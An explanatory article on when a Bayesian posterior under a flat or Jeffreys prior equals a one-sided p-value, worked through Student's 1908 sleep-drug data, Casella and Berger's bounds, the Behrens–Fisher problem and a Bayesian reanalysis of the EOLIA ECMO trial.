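# Can a Bayesian posterior under a non-informative prior carry the same information from the data as a p-value?

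## What a p-value and a posterior each report

A p-value and a Bayesian posterior both summarise what data indicate about an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug or the bias of a coin. A p-value is a probability in the frequentist sense, meaning the share of times a result would occur if someone repeated the same study many times. Bayesians also assign probabilities to hypotheses, as degrees of belief. A posterior is the probability distribution a Bayesian assigns to the unknown quantity after seeing the data. Calculating it requires a prior, which is the distribution assigned to the same quantity before seeing the data.

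*Non-informative priors do not exist* (Bernardo, Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a published conversation, traces the Bayesian approach to Thomas Bayes in 1763 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1812, who both used priors that treat all values alike. By the early 1920s many statisticians had seen that this made no sense as a universal rule. Most were also unwilling to put personal opinions into scientific work, so they moved to methods that depend only on an assumed probability model for the data. The p-value, which Karl Pearson had introduced in 1900 and Ronald Fisher popularised from 1925, became the best known of these. Some Bayesians responded by looking for priors that add almost nothing to the data. With such a prior, the posterior would also seem to come from the data alone, which raises the question of whether it carries the same information as the p-value.

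### The p-value

Suppose a fertiliser trial finds that treated plots yield 2 kg more than untreated ones on average, with a standard error of 1 kg. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. The estimate is two standard errors above zero, so its z-value is 2.

To calculate a p-value, the analyst picks a null hypothesis, here that the fertiliser has no effect, and a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The z-value can serve as the test statistic in this trial. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written on behalf of the American Statistical Association, gives essentially this definition.

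If the true effect is zero and the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a z-value of 2 or more occurs in about 2.3% of repetitions, so the one-sided p-value for z = 2 is 0.023. The two-sided p-value also includes results of −2 or lower, which are equally likely, so it is 0.046. In general, the one-sided p-value is Φ(−z) and the two-sided p-value is 2Φ(−|z|), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

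The two-sided p-value tests the null hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, and the one-sided p-value tests the null hypothesis that it is zero or negative. Analysts still calculate the one-sided p-value assuming an effect of zero because, of all the values its null hypothesis allows, zero makes a high estimate most probable.

Both 0.023 and 0.046 are probabilities of data, but people very often misread them as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01, for example, does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also give the probability of that assumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error first among 25 misinterpretations.

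*P Values* (Schervish, 1996) adds a logical argument that p-values cannot be probabilities of hypotheses. An effect that is exactly zero is also "zero or negative", so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first, whatever anyone believes about the fertiliser. Yet the p-value is 0.023 for "zero or negative" and 0.046 for "exactly zero". Schervish cites an American employment discrimination case, *E.E.O.C. vs. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond*, in which the plaintiff's statistician had to explain to a judge why the right figure was 0.037 (one-sided) rather than 0.074 (two-sided).

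This means p-values are not, in general, probabilities of hypotheses. In some problems, though, a particular p-value does equal a particular posterior probability. A trial of sleep drugs from Student's time is a clear example.

### The likelihood and Bayes' theorem

The Bayesian calculation starts from the same normal curve but holds the estimate fixed at 2 kg and varies the true effect. The likelihood describes how probable that estimate would be under each possible true effect. For an effect of θ kg, it is proportional to exp(−(2 − θ)²/2). An effect of +1 kg is one standard error from the estimate and an effect of −1 kg is three standard errors away, so the data are e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under +1 kg as under −1 kg.

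In statistics, the likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the data given that value. The term is misleading, as Greenland and colleagues point out, because in ordinary English the "likelihood" of a value would be the probability that it is the true one. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, and they needn't add up to 1. The likelihood involves only the result that occurred, whereas the p-value also includes more extreme results.

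Bayes' theorem turns a likelihood into a distribution for θ:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ (the total of prior × likelihood over all values of θ)

The division just makes the posterior add up to 1. To see how the prior matters, suppose +1 and −1 are the only possible effects. Someone who gives them equal prior probability ends with odds of 55 to 1 for +1, which leaves −1 a posterior probability of about 0.018. Someone with the same data and likelihood who starts out nine to one in favour of −1 ends with odds of 55 to 9 for +1, which leaves −1 a probability of about 0.14.

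In a real analysis θ can take any value on a continuous scale, so the prior and posterior are curves, and probabilities are areas under them. The area under the posterior to the right of zero is the probability that the fertiliser raises the yield. This is a directional posterior probability, the probability that the parameter lies on a stated side of the null value. It is the natural quantity to compare with a one-sided p-value.

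### What "non-informative" has meant

A flat prior, which has the same density at every value, is the obvious candidate for a prior that adds no information. The posterior is then the likelihood, rescaled so that its area is 1.

Whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. Suppose we know only that a standard deviation lies between 0 and 2. A flat prior on the standard deviation gives a probability of 1/2 that it is below 1. The variance, its square, lies between 0 and 4, and a flat prior on the variance gives a probability of 1/4 that the variance is below 1. But the variance is below 1 exactly when the standard deviation is, so treating all values as equally probable because we know nothing more gives two different probabilities for the same event.

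The problem also arises with discrete possibilities. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example from Glenn Shafer about life around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", treating them equally gives life a probability of 1/2. Splitting "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets" lowers that probability to 1/3. They think this matters less in practice than it might seem, since scientific judgement usually picks out a sensible list of possibilities.

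In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale the analyst uses. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ), where the Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. Changing the scale from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², so it multiplies the square root by |dθ/dφ|. Any probability density changes by the same factor, so an analyst who applies the rule to the standard deviation gets the same prior as one who applies it to the variance.

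The Jeffreys prior depends on the kind of parameter. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a tutorial, gives the two standard cases. The prior is flat for a location parameter, which shifts the whole distribution of the data along the line (like the fertiliser effect). For a scale parameter σ, such as a standard deviation, the prior is proportional to 1/σ, which is equivalent to a flat prior on the logarithm of σ. When both parameters are unknown, the general rule gives 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected this result because, in a problem with many unknown means and one shared standard deviation, the rule would leave the uncertainty about each mean no greater with ten means to estimate than with one. He instead treated the mean and the standard deviation separately, which gives 1/σ.

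A flat prior on the whole line and the prior 1/σ on the positive numbers each have an infinite area under them, so they are not probability distributions. Such priors are called improper. They often still give a usable posterior, because the likelihood falls away fast enough for prior × likelihood to have a finite area. In the fertiliser trial, a flat prior confined to effects between −100 and +100 kg gives practically the same posterior as one over the whole line, so one can think of the improper prior as a limit of ordinary ones.

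Whether the area is finite after the data has to be checked case by case. Bernardo and colleagues mention analysts who ran a standard simulation method with an improper prior and plotted convincing posteriors that did not exist, because the area was still infinite. Even a finite area is only the minimum requirement. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, study problems where the posteriors have finite area, but some event has a higher posterior probability than its frequency in repeated samples, by at least a fixed margin, for every possible data set and every true value of the parameter. An ordinary prior cannot produce that mismatch, because the two figures must be equal when averaged over the prior and the data. They prove that in such a problem ordinary priors cannot give posteriors arbitrarily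 close, on average over the data, to those from the improper prior. The improper prior can still be a limit of ordinary priors for each data set taken singly.

Bernardo argues that no prior is truly non-informative, because any prior reflects some knowledge. He thinks the realistic aim is a prior that lets the data dominate for a given model and quantity of interest. A prior that does this for one quantity may not do it for another. For example, flat priors on many separate means imply strong knowledge about the sum of their squares, since nearly all of the prior mass lies where that sum is huge. Jeffreys came to regard such priors as conventions, like units of measurement, which scientists could settle "by international agreement". Kass and Wasserman side with this view and prefer to call them reference priors. They also warn that relying on any default is dangerous when the sample is small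 relative to the number of parameters. Calling a prior "non-informative" is therefore a fairly modest claim that a formal rule chose it to contribute as little as possible.

### What each measure needs besides the data

| Ingredient | P-value | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model of how the data arise | needed | needed |
| A null hypothesis | needed | not needed to compute the curve |
| A test statistic | needed | not needed |
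| A sampling plan | needed | needed only if the prior depends on it |
| A prior | not needed | needed |

Both measures rest on a model. In the fertiliser trial, the model includes the normal curve, the independence of the plots and the random allocation of the treatment. Greenland and colleagues stress that it also includes assumptions about how the analysis was done, for example that nobody ran several analyses and presented the one with the smallest p-value. A p-value tests all of these assumptions together, so a tiny one may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that another part of the model is wrong. The posterior has the same weakness, since a wrong model gives a wrong likelihood.

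A p-value adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one, including results that did not happen. The analyst therefore needs to know the sampling plan, because the rule for when to stop collecting data determines which results were possible. The same data can give different p-values under different stopping rules, even with only six coin flips. The p-value also depends on the test statistic, which defines how extreme each result is.

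Once the prior and likelihood are specified, calculating the posterior requires no further information about the sampling plan. However, some formal rules for choosing priors take the sampling plan into account, so it can still affect the posterior through the prior. Even a flat prior is an assumption, because someone has to choose the scale on which it is flat.

Neither a p-value nor a posterior depends on the data alone, although people say that both "let the data speak for themselves." A p-value also depends on a model, a null hypothesis, a test statistic and a sampling plan, and a posterior also depends on a model and a prior.

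### Three senses of "the same information"

Whether the two carry the same information depends on what "the same" means, and there are at least three things it could mean.

Carrying the same information could mean that the p-value and the posterior probability are equal, or that they add up to 1. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of experiments in which companies compare two versions of a product, gives a current example.

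According to the overview, under a flat prior and a normal model for the two groups, the posterior probability that one version is better is exactly 1 minus the one-sided p-value. For an estimate two standard errors above zero, that probability is 0.977. Several commercial platforms use flat or nearly flat priors by default, and on this account their users are doing frequentist inference "under a different vocabulary".

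Two summaries can differ as numbers and still determine each other, once the study design is known. For example, anyone who knows that the estimate was positive can convert a one-sided p-value of 0.023 to a two-sided p-value of 0.046, or the reverse. A p-value and a whole posterior can be related in the same way. A one-sided p-value of 0.023 corresponds to a z-value of 2. If the standard error is 1 kg, the estimate is 2 kg, which fixes the likelihood, and a stated prior then fixes the posterior. The standard error is needed because an estimate of 0.2 kg with a standard error of 0.1 kg gives the same p-value. A p-value and a posterior probability can determine each other even when they are far apart, as they can be when the prior gives positive probability to one exact value, such as an equal proportion of boys and girls at birth.

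Finally, "the same information" could mean the same warrant, that is, equally good reason to believe or doubt the hypothesis. This is the sense most people care about and the hardest to pin down, since statisticians don't agree on what measures evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) lists 21 properties that one school or another has required of such a measure, and compares p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and a newer measure based on betting against them. No measure has all 21. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value of about 0.05 gives little reason to doubt the null hypothesis if there is nothing else to go on.

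Even when a p-value and a posterior probability match numerically, they may not justify the same conclusion. A posterior probability of 0.977 is a reason to be 97.7% confident only for someone who accepts the model and thinks the prior fairly represents what they knew beforehand. A flat prior on the fertiliser effect treats a gain of 1,000 kg per plot as just as credible as a gain of 1 kg, which no farmer believes. Bernardo, who spent much of his career developing priors of this kind, says in the 1997 conversation that he would not systematically be prepared to bet on the resulting posteriors, because his own beliefs may be quite different.

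## Student's sleep drug trial: one-sided tests of a mean, where the two agree

In 1908 William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out how to draw conclusions from the mean of a small sample. His first example was a trial of two sleep drugs. Ten patients took both drugs, and for each patient Student subtracted the extra hours of sleep on drug 1 from the extra hours on drug 2. The differences were 1.2, 2.4, 1.3, 1.3, 0, 1.0, 1.8, 0.8, 4.6 and 1.4 hours, with a mean of 1.58.

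Student divided this mean by the standard deviation of the differences, which he put at 1.17 hours, and looked up the result in a table he had calculated for samples of ten. He read off a probability of 0.9985, or odds of about 666 to 1, that drug 2 was better.

A modern analyst would run a one-sided t-test on the same ten numbers. The standard deviation is now 1.23, because the modern formula divides by 9 instead of 10, and the standard error is 1.23/√10 = 0.39 hours. The test statistic is t = 1.58/0.39 = 4.06. If the drugs were equally good on average, a t of 4.06 or more would occur in about 0.14% of trials, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0014. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.9986, which matches Student's figure apart from rounding.

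The two numbers agree, but Student was describing the probability that a drug is better, while the t-test gives a probability of data. *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"* (Zabell, 2008) describes Student as a Bayesian in outlook at the time. In another 1908 paper, Student wrote that a statement about a population needs a prior as well as the behaviour of samples, and that the prior can hardly ever be known. His article with the sleep data doesn't state a prior. In it, he calculated how sample means scatter around a known population mean, then used the resulting table to find the chance that the unknown population mean lies on one side of zero. In 1922 he told Fisher that he had tried other priors and given up on them, because with ordinary samples they "made a fool of the actual sample". He had used a flat prior ever since, where he could handle the mathematics.

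The data are poor. According to the James Lind Library, two young doctors ran the trial with eleven patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and Student misread what they had compared. Zabell adds that each patient's figure is an average over three to six measurements, so the figures do not all have the same standard deviation. These faults affect the p-value and the posterior equally, because both use the same model. The rest of the calculation treats the ten differences as independent draws from one normal distribution.

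### Why a flat prior gives the p-value

In the simplest case, the analyst already knows the standard error. Let x be the estimate and θ the true advantage of drug 2. Changing θ shifts the bell curve for x without changing its shape. The density therefore depends on x and θ only through the error of the estimate, x − θ, and we can write it as f(x − θ).

The one-sided p-value sets θ to zero and adds up the density of every estimate from x upwards:

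p = ∫ f(u) du, from u = x to ∞

With a flat prior, the posterior density of θ is f(x − θ), now read as a function of θ. Its total area is already 1. The posterior probability that drug 2 is no better is the area at or below zero:

P(θ ≤ 0 | x) = ∫ f(x − θ) dθ, from θ = −∞ to 0

Substituting u = x − θ changes the upper limit θ = 0 to u = x and the lower limit θ = −∞ to u = ∞. The integral is then the same as the one for p, so P(θ ≤ 0 | x) = p.

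Both calculations give the probability that the estimate is too high by at least 1.58 hours. The frequentist fixes the true advantage at zero and lets the estimate vary, while the Bayesian fixes the estimate at 1.58 and lets the true advantage vary. Before the trial, the error has density f whatever the true advantage is. A flat prior leaves that density unchanged once the estimate is known, because it makes no estimate more likely to be too high than any other. An informative prior changes the density. For example, someone who expected a small difference would suspect that an estimate of 1.58 hours was too high.

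*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, a review, goes through this derivation for a normal mean and concludes that the two "provide the same information". For this model that is true in a fairly strong sense, because the argument works for any null value, not just zero. In the sleep trial (using the t distribution discussed below), the posterior probability that drug 2 adds an hour or less of sleep over drug 1 is 0.085, and so is the one-sided p-value against that null hypothesis. Repeating this for every null value would give the whole posterior from p-values alone.

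The Bayesian has not counted any results that didn't happen, though. Guth and Namjoo (2023), in *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers*, work out what she would conclude if she learned only that the estimate was at least as extreme as x. She would multiply her prior density at each θ by the p-value calculated for that θ, then rescale. Their formula holds for any prior and any shape of density, but the result is not the posterior she gets from knowing the exact estimate. With a flat prior on the whole line, the formula gives no posterior, because the p-value approaches 1 for large θ and the area under the product is therefore infinite.

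### Allowing for an unknown standard deviation

The true standard deviation in the sleep trial was unknown, so the t-test used an estimate of 1.23 hours from the ten patients. If 1.23 hours had been the known value, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.00002 instead of 0.0014. Most of the t-test's p-value therefore comes from the chance that the estimate was too low.

A Bayesian needs a prior for the standard deviation σ as well as for the mean μ. Jeffreys's choice was flat in μ and proportional to 1/σ. For n normal observations with mean x̄, let S be the sum of their squared distances from x̄ (13.6 in the sleep trial). The likelihood is proportional to

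σ⁻ⁿ exp(−Q/2σ²), where Q = S + n(x̄ − μ)²

Multiplying by 1/σ and integrating over all σ leaves a function of μ alone, proportional to Q^(−n/2). Dividing Q by the constant S gives

posterior(μ) ∝ [1 + t²/(n − 1)]^(−n/2), where t = (x̄ − μ)√n/s and s² = S/(n − 1)

This is the density of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. In the t-test, t has this distribution over repeated samples with μ fixed, while in the posterior it has the same distribution because μ is uncertain and x̄ and s are fixed. The posterior probability that μ ≤ 0 is therefore exactly the one-sided p-value, 0.0014. *Reconnecting p-Value and Posterior Probability Under One- and Two-Sided Tests* (Shi and Yin, 2020) derives the equality for a known variance and relies on simulations when the variance is unknown, but no simulation is needed with the prior 1/σ.

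Zabell points out that two earlier writers, Jakob Lüroth in 1876 and Francis Edgeworth in 1883, had already derived the t distribution as a posterior. Later writers got different degrees of freedom because they in effect used different priors for σ. The choice makes a real difference with ten patients:

| Prior (flat in μ) | Degrees of freedom | Posterior probability that drug 2 is no better | Odds that it is better |
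| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flat in σ | 8 | 0.0025 | about 400 to 1 |
| 1/σ | 9 | 0.0014 | about 700 to 1 |
| 1/σ² | 10 | 0.0008 | about 1,200 to 1 |

All three priors have some claim to be non-informative, but only 1/σ reproduces the t-test. Jeffreys preferred it for other reasons. However, an analyst who picks it because it reproduces the t-test can't cite the agreement as independent support for either method.

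### How weak the prior has to be

No one really holds a flat prior over the whole line, so it matters how close an ordinary prior comes. Take a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and an estimate x with a known standard error s. The posterior is also normal, with mean xτ²/(τ² + s²) and standard deviation τs/√(τ² + s²). Dividing one by the other gives

P(θ ≤ 0 | x) = Φ(−z·τ/√(τ² + s²)), where z = x/s

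The prior shrinks the z-value by the factor τ/√(τ² + s²), which approaches 1 as τ grows.

| Prior standard deviation | z = 1.645 | z = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ = s | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| τ = 3s | 0.059 | 0.0022 |
| τ = 10s | 0.051 | 0.0014 |
| flat prior (equals the p-value) | 0.050 | 0.0013 |

At z = 1.645, a prior with a standard deviation of one standard error makes the posterior probability more than twice the p-value. With a prior standard deviation of three standard errors, the two differ by less than one percentage point. In the sleep trial, three standard errors is about 1.2 hours, so a doctor who doubted that the drugs could differ by much more than two hours would have a prior of about this width. The relative difference is larger for smaller p-values. At z = 3, the same prior makes the posterior probability about 1.6 times the p-value.

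The posterior probability also depends on where the prior is centred. With τ = 10s and z = 1.645, moving the centre one prior standard deviation below zero raises the posterior probability to 0.062, and moving it the same distance above zero lowers it to 0.041. *A Comparison of the Bayesian Posterior Probability and the Frequentist p-Value* (2025) notes that the posterior probability can be equal to, above or below the one-sided p-value, depending on the prior.

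But when the prior is centred on the null value, the p-value is the lowest figure in each column. Greenland and Poole (2013) suggest using this to interpret published results. They say that, under certain conditions, the one-sided p-value at the prior median is an approximate lower bound on the posterior probability that the estimate lies on the wrong side of that median.

### Casella and Berger's lower bounds

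The most detailed study of such bounds is by Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*. They were replying to work on exact null hypotheses, where p-values come out far below posterior probabilities, and wanted to know whether one-sided tests have the same problem. They considered a single observation x with density f(x − θ) and the null hypothesis θ ≤ 0. Since a p-value doesn't favour either hypothesis in advance, they compared it with "impartial" priors, which put probability 1/2 on each side of zero. They then looked for the smallest posterior probability of the null hypothesis (strictly the infimum, a limit that no prior in the class need reach) within four classes of prior. For a normal observation with p = 0.05, the results are:

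| Class of priors | Smallest posterior probability of θ ≤ 0 |
| --- | --- |
| any prior with 1/2 on each side | 0 |
| symmetric about zero | 0 |
| symmetric about zero, with a single peak | 0.05 |
| normal, centred on zero | 0.05 |

The first two classes include some strange priors. In the fertiliser example, a symmetric prior on only two possible effects, +1 and −1, gave −1 a posterior probability of 0.018 when the p-value was 0.023. If the possible effects are +3 and −3 instead, the same estimate of +2 gives −3 a posterior probability of about 6 in a million, because that estimate is far less likely if the effect is −3 than if it is +3. Moving the two points further apart brings the probability as close to zero as one likes.

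A single peak rules this out, since such a prior can't give more weight to distant values than to nearer ones. Casella and Berger prove that the smallest posterior probability for these priors equals p if f is symmetric and has a monotone likelihood ratio. A monotone likelihood ratio means that the larger the observation, the more strongly it supports a higher θ over a lower one. The normal distribution satisfies both conditions.

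The proof is easiest to see with a prior that is flat between −k and k and zero elsewhere. Widening it slightly adds a thin slice at −k and another at k. Their likelihoods are f(x + k) and f(x − k), so the null hypothesis gets a share f(x + k)/[f(x + k) + f(x − k)] of what the slices add. For positive x, this share starts at 1/2 and falls steadily as k grows, because f has a monotone likelihood ratio. The posterior probability of the null hypothesis is a weighted average of all the shares so far, so it also falls, and its limit is the flat-prior value, p. Any symmetric single-peaked prior is a mixture of these flat priors, so its posterior probability is an average of numbers that are all above p.

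The Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, is symmetric but breaks the second condition. For an observation of x = 2 the p-value is 0.148, but a prior that is flat between about −4 and 4 gives a posterior probability of only 0.119. The p-value therefore understates the support for the alternative compared with this ordinary prior. Widening the prior beyond 4 raises the posterior probability back toward 0.148 because of the heavy tails. At k = 100, the observation is 102 units from the slice at −100 and 98 from the slice at 100, and these distances are almost equally plausible under a Cauchy curve. Nearly half of what the slices add therefore goes to the null hypothesis.

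Another of their theorems drops the conditions on f and applies to any bounded prior as it is stretched wider. In the limit, only the prior's heights just below and just above zero matter. If the heights are equal, the posterior probability tends to p. If the prior is twice as high just above zero as just below, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.026. So a very spread-out prior can still affect the answer if it has a step at the null value.

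In *Comment*, a response published in the same issue, Pratt (1987) was not very impressed by the bounds. He argued that a small lower bound is not very informative, because the actual posterior probability may be far above it. For example, the class of normal priors includes some so concentrated around zero that the data barely change them, and for p = 0.05 the posterior probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.5. He also thought the setting was narrow, because few test statistics have a density that is known except for its location, and even t does not. With several observations from a location family that isn't normal, the sample usually contains relevant information besides the test statistic, and this information can raise or lower the posterior probability.

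In 1965 Pratt had stated what he considered the more important fact, that in ordinary one-sided problems the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is *usually* close to the p-value, as long as the sample isn't small and the prior isn't jagged. With enough data, the likelihood is nearly a narrow normal curve centred on the estimate. A smooth prior is almost flat across that curve, so the posterior probability is close to Φ(−z). Casella and Berger also credit DeGroot (1973) with constructing families of alternative distributions and improper priors for which the match is exact. Pratt's claim covers more of what researchers do, but it is approximate, and Casella and Berger's theorems don't need a large sample.

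### A test of direction

Student's odds of 666 to 1 are (1 − p)/p. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* identifies this ratio as an approximate Bayes factor comparing a positive effect with a negative one. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, each averaged over that hypothesis's prior. Jeffreys likewise took the tail area as the chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of zero, "provided that there is no question whether the difference is zero". *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* uses a newer name for this chance, the local false sign rate.

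Marsman and Wagenmakers, in *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* (2017), conclude that p-values can serve as Bayesian tests of direction, but only under Jeffreys's proviso that the researcher knows from the outset that the effect isn't exactly zero. The proviso is needed because a smooth prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability, and the data can't change that.

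It is often easier to tell which direction an effect goes than whether there is one. In *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog written with Quentin Gronau, Wagenmakers describes losing a board game to his son by 5 games to 2. With a flat prior on the son's chance of winning a game, the odds that he is the better player rather than the worse one are about 6 to 1. But the score is only 1.3 times as probable if the son is better as if the two are equally good, so the seven games provide almost no evidence about whether they differ in skill.

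The frequentist one-sided test gives the same p-value whether the null hypothesis is "zero or less" or "exactly zero". Wagenmakers objects to this in Bayesian Spectacles' *Curiouser and Curiouser*, using a sample mean that falls exactly on the null value. The one-sided p-value is then 0.5 however large the sample. That is right for the direction of the effect, because the data are evenly balanced. But a large sample with a mean of exactly zero strongly supports an effect of zero over a positive one, and a p-value of 0.5 doesn't reflect that. So the p-value and the posterior agree only when the null hypothesis is "zero or less". Casella and Berger would reply that few experimenters care whether an effect is exactly zero, and that a prior with a lump of probability there isn't impartial.

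The two-sided p-value, 0.0028 for the sleep trial, has no equally natural reading. Shi and Yin match it by doubling the smaller of the two directional posterior probabilities, but they acknowledge that the result isn't the probability of any single event. Pratt had found a reading that does use a single event, though he didn't think much of it. One minus the two-sided p-value is often about the posterior probability that the true effect lies between zero and twice the estimate. In the sleep trial, this means a 99.7% probability that drug 2's advantage is between 0 and 3.16 hours. A doctor would have little reason to ask about that interval, because its upper end is just zero reflected about the estimate.

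### If each drug had gone to different patients

Suppose the trial had used twenty patients, ten for each drug, and had produced the same two columns of numbers. The difference in means would still be 1.58 hours, but its standard error would rise from 0.39 to 0.85, because the comparison would no longer cancel differences between good and bad sleepers. The test statistic would fall to 1.86.

The earlier argument still works if the two groups have the same unknown standard deviation. With a flat prior on both means and a prior proportional to 1/σ on their shared standard deviation σ, the posterior probability that drug 2 is no better equals the p-value from a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, and both are 0.040.

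Now let the groups have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, both unknown. Statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem. The natural extension of Jeffreys's prior is 1/(σ₁σ₂), which gives each mean its own t posterior with 9 degrees of freedom. The standard errors of the two means are 0.57 and 0.63, so the posterior for the difference is that of

1.58 + 0.57·T₁ + 0.63·T₂

where T₁ and T₂ are independent t variables. About 0.049 of it lies below zero. The usual test, due to B. L. Welch, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.040, so the exact agreement has gone.

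The usual test has no exact p-value here, so it isn't obvious which number is wrong. Under the null hypothesis the means are equal, but the ratio σ₁/σ₂ can take any value, and the distribution of the test statistic depends on that ratio. If the standard deviations are equal, a statistic of 1.86 or more has probability 0.040. If one is far larger than the other, the smaller one hardly matters, which leaves only 9 degrees of freedom, and the probability is 0.048. Welch's test uses the data to estimate where the true ratio lies between these extremes.

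The Bayesian figure of 0.049 is above both extremes, so it is conservative by frequentist standards. Someone who announced that drug 2 was better whenever the posterior probability that it was worse was 0.05 or less would be wrong in only about 4% of trials if the drugs were equally good and the standard deviations equal. The gap between 0.049 and 0.040 would rarely change a conclusion about a sleep drug, but it shows that the posterior probability and the p-value can differ even with a normal model, a one-sided hypothesis and standard non-informative priors.

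### Matching in large samples

Outside these special cases, the agreement is usually approximate at best. Statisticians check it through coverage, the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. If the coverage of one-sided intervals equals their posterior probability at every level, so that a 95% interval has 95% coverage and so on, then the directional posterior probability behaves like a p-value. A prior that achieves this, exactly or approximately, is called a matching prior.

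In 1963 Welch and H. W. Peers worked out which prior gives one-sided intervals the most accurate coverage in a smooth model with one parameter and continuous data. The gap between actual and intended coverage shrinks like 1/√n under most smooth priors, where n is the sample size, but like 1/n under the Jeffreys prior. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations cuts the gap by a factor of about 10 under most smooth priors and about 100 under the Jeffreys prior.

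For many models, the likelihood is wider at some parameter values than at others, so the error of the estimate depends on the true value. Stretching or squeezing the parameter's scale can make the Fisher information the same everywhere. The estimate and the parameter then enter the density almost only through their difference, so a flat prior on the new scale, which is the Jeffreys prior, nearly reproduces the p-value.

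Suppose the lifetimes of light bulbs follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ, and the null hypothesis is that θ is no more than some advertised value. The Jeffreys prior is 1/θ, which is flat in the logarithm of θ. With this prior, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis equals the one-sided p-value exactly for any number of bulbs, because on the logarithmic scale changing θ only shifts the distribution of the total lifetime. If the p-value is 0.05, a flat prior on θ itself gives a posterior probability of 0.026 with ten bulbs and 0.041 with a hundred. The flat prior gives more weight to long lifetimes, and it takes a fair amount of data to make that effect small.

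Welch and Peers's result doesn't carry over automatically to models with more parameters. In the sleep trial, Jeffreys's general rule gives the prior 1/σ², which doesn't reproduce the t-test. The prior 1/σ does, but finding it requires first choosing the mean as the quantity of interest.

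## The EOLIA trial: a p-value of 0.09 reported as a 96% probability of benefit

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the lungs become so inflamed and full of fluid that a ventilator may no longer get enough oxygen into the blood. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood from a large vein through a device outside the body that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, then returns it to the patient. The treatment is expensive and has serious risks, and specialists disagreed for years about whether it saves lives.

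The EOLIA trial, published in 2018, tested ECMO on 249 patients with very severe ARDS. The investigators randomly assigned 124 patients to early ECMO and 125 to conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue treatment. Within 60 days, 44 patients (35%) in the ECMO group had died, against 57 (46%) in the control group. The relative risk, which is the ECMO group's death rate divided by the control group's, was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.04. The two-sided p-value was 0.09.

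The investigators had designed the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%, and the monitoring board stopped it early for futility, meaning it seemed unlikely to show a benefit. Since p was above 0.05, the investigators concluded that early ECMO had not significantly reduced mortality. Other doctors weren't sure what to make of an 11-point difference in mortality that wasn't statistically significant. According to one editorial, routine ECMO was no better than using it only as a rescue treatment. According to another, ECMO "probably has some benefit".

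Later that year, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the same deaths with Bayesian methods. The team included Alain Combes, who had led EOLIA. So that the results would depend essentially on the trial alone, they used a "minimally informative" prior as one of their priors, giving the logarithm of the relative risk a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. (On a log scale, halving the death rate and doubling it are equally far from no effect.) With this prior, the posterior probability that early ECMO reduces mortality was 96%.

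### Where the 96% comes from

Halving the p-value of 0.09 gives 0.045, the one-sided p-value for the null hypothesis that ECMO does not reduce mortality. If the prior is flat and the estimate is roughly normal, the posterior probability of that hypothesis is also about 0.045, as with Student's sleep drugs, so the probability of benefit is about 95.5%. Readers of the original article could have done this arithmetic themselves, so the 96% adds no evidence beyond the p-value.

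A prior with a standard deviation of 10 on the log scale gives a probability of almost one half to ECMO multiplying or dividing the death rate by more than 1,000. With 46% of the control group dying, even an ECMO group with no survivors would have a relative risk of only about 2.2. *Bayesian reanalysis of early remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19 in outpatients* warns against priors like this because they ignore what doctors know and make the output harder to interpret. In EOLIA, the absurd values barely affect the posterior because the likelihood is practically zero there. Nearly all of the likelihood lies between relative risks of 0.5 and 1.1, where the height of the prior varies by less than 1%.

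The match between 95.5% and 96% is slightly lucky, though. Goligher and colleagues used the numbers of deaths, which give a ratio of death rates of 0.78. The published ratio of 0.76 presumably allows for the trial's interim analyses. A simple test on the counts gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of benefit of about 95%.

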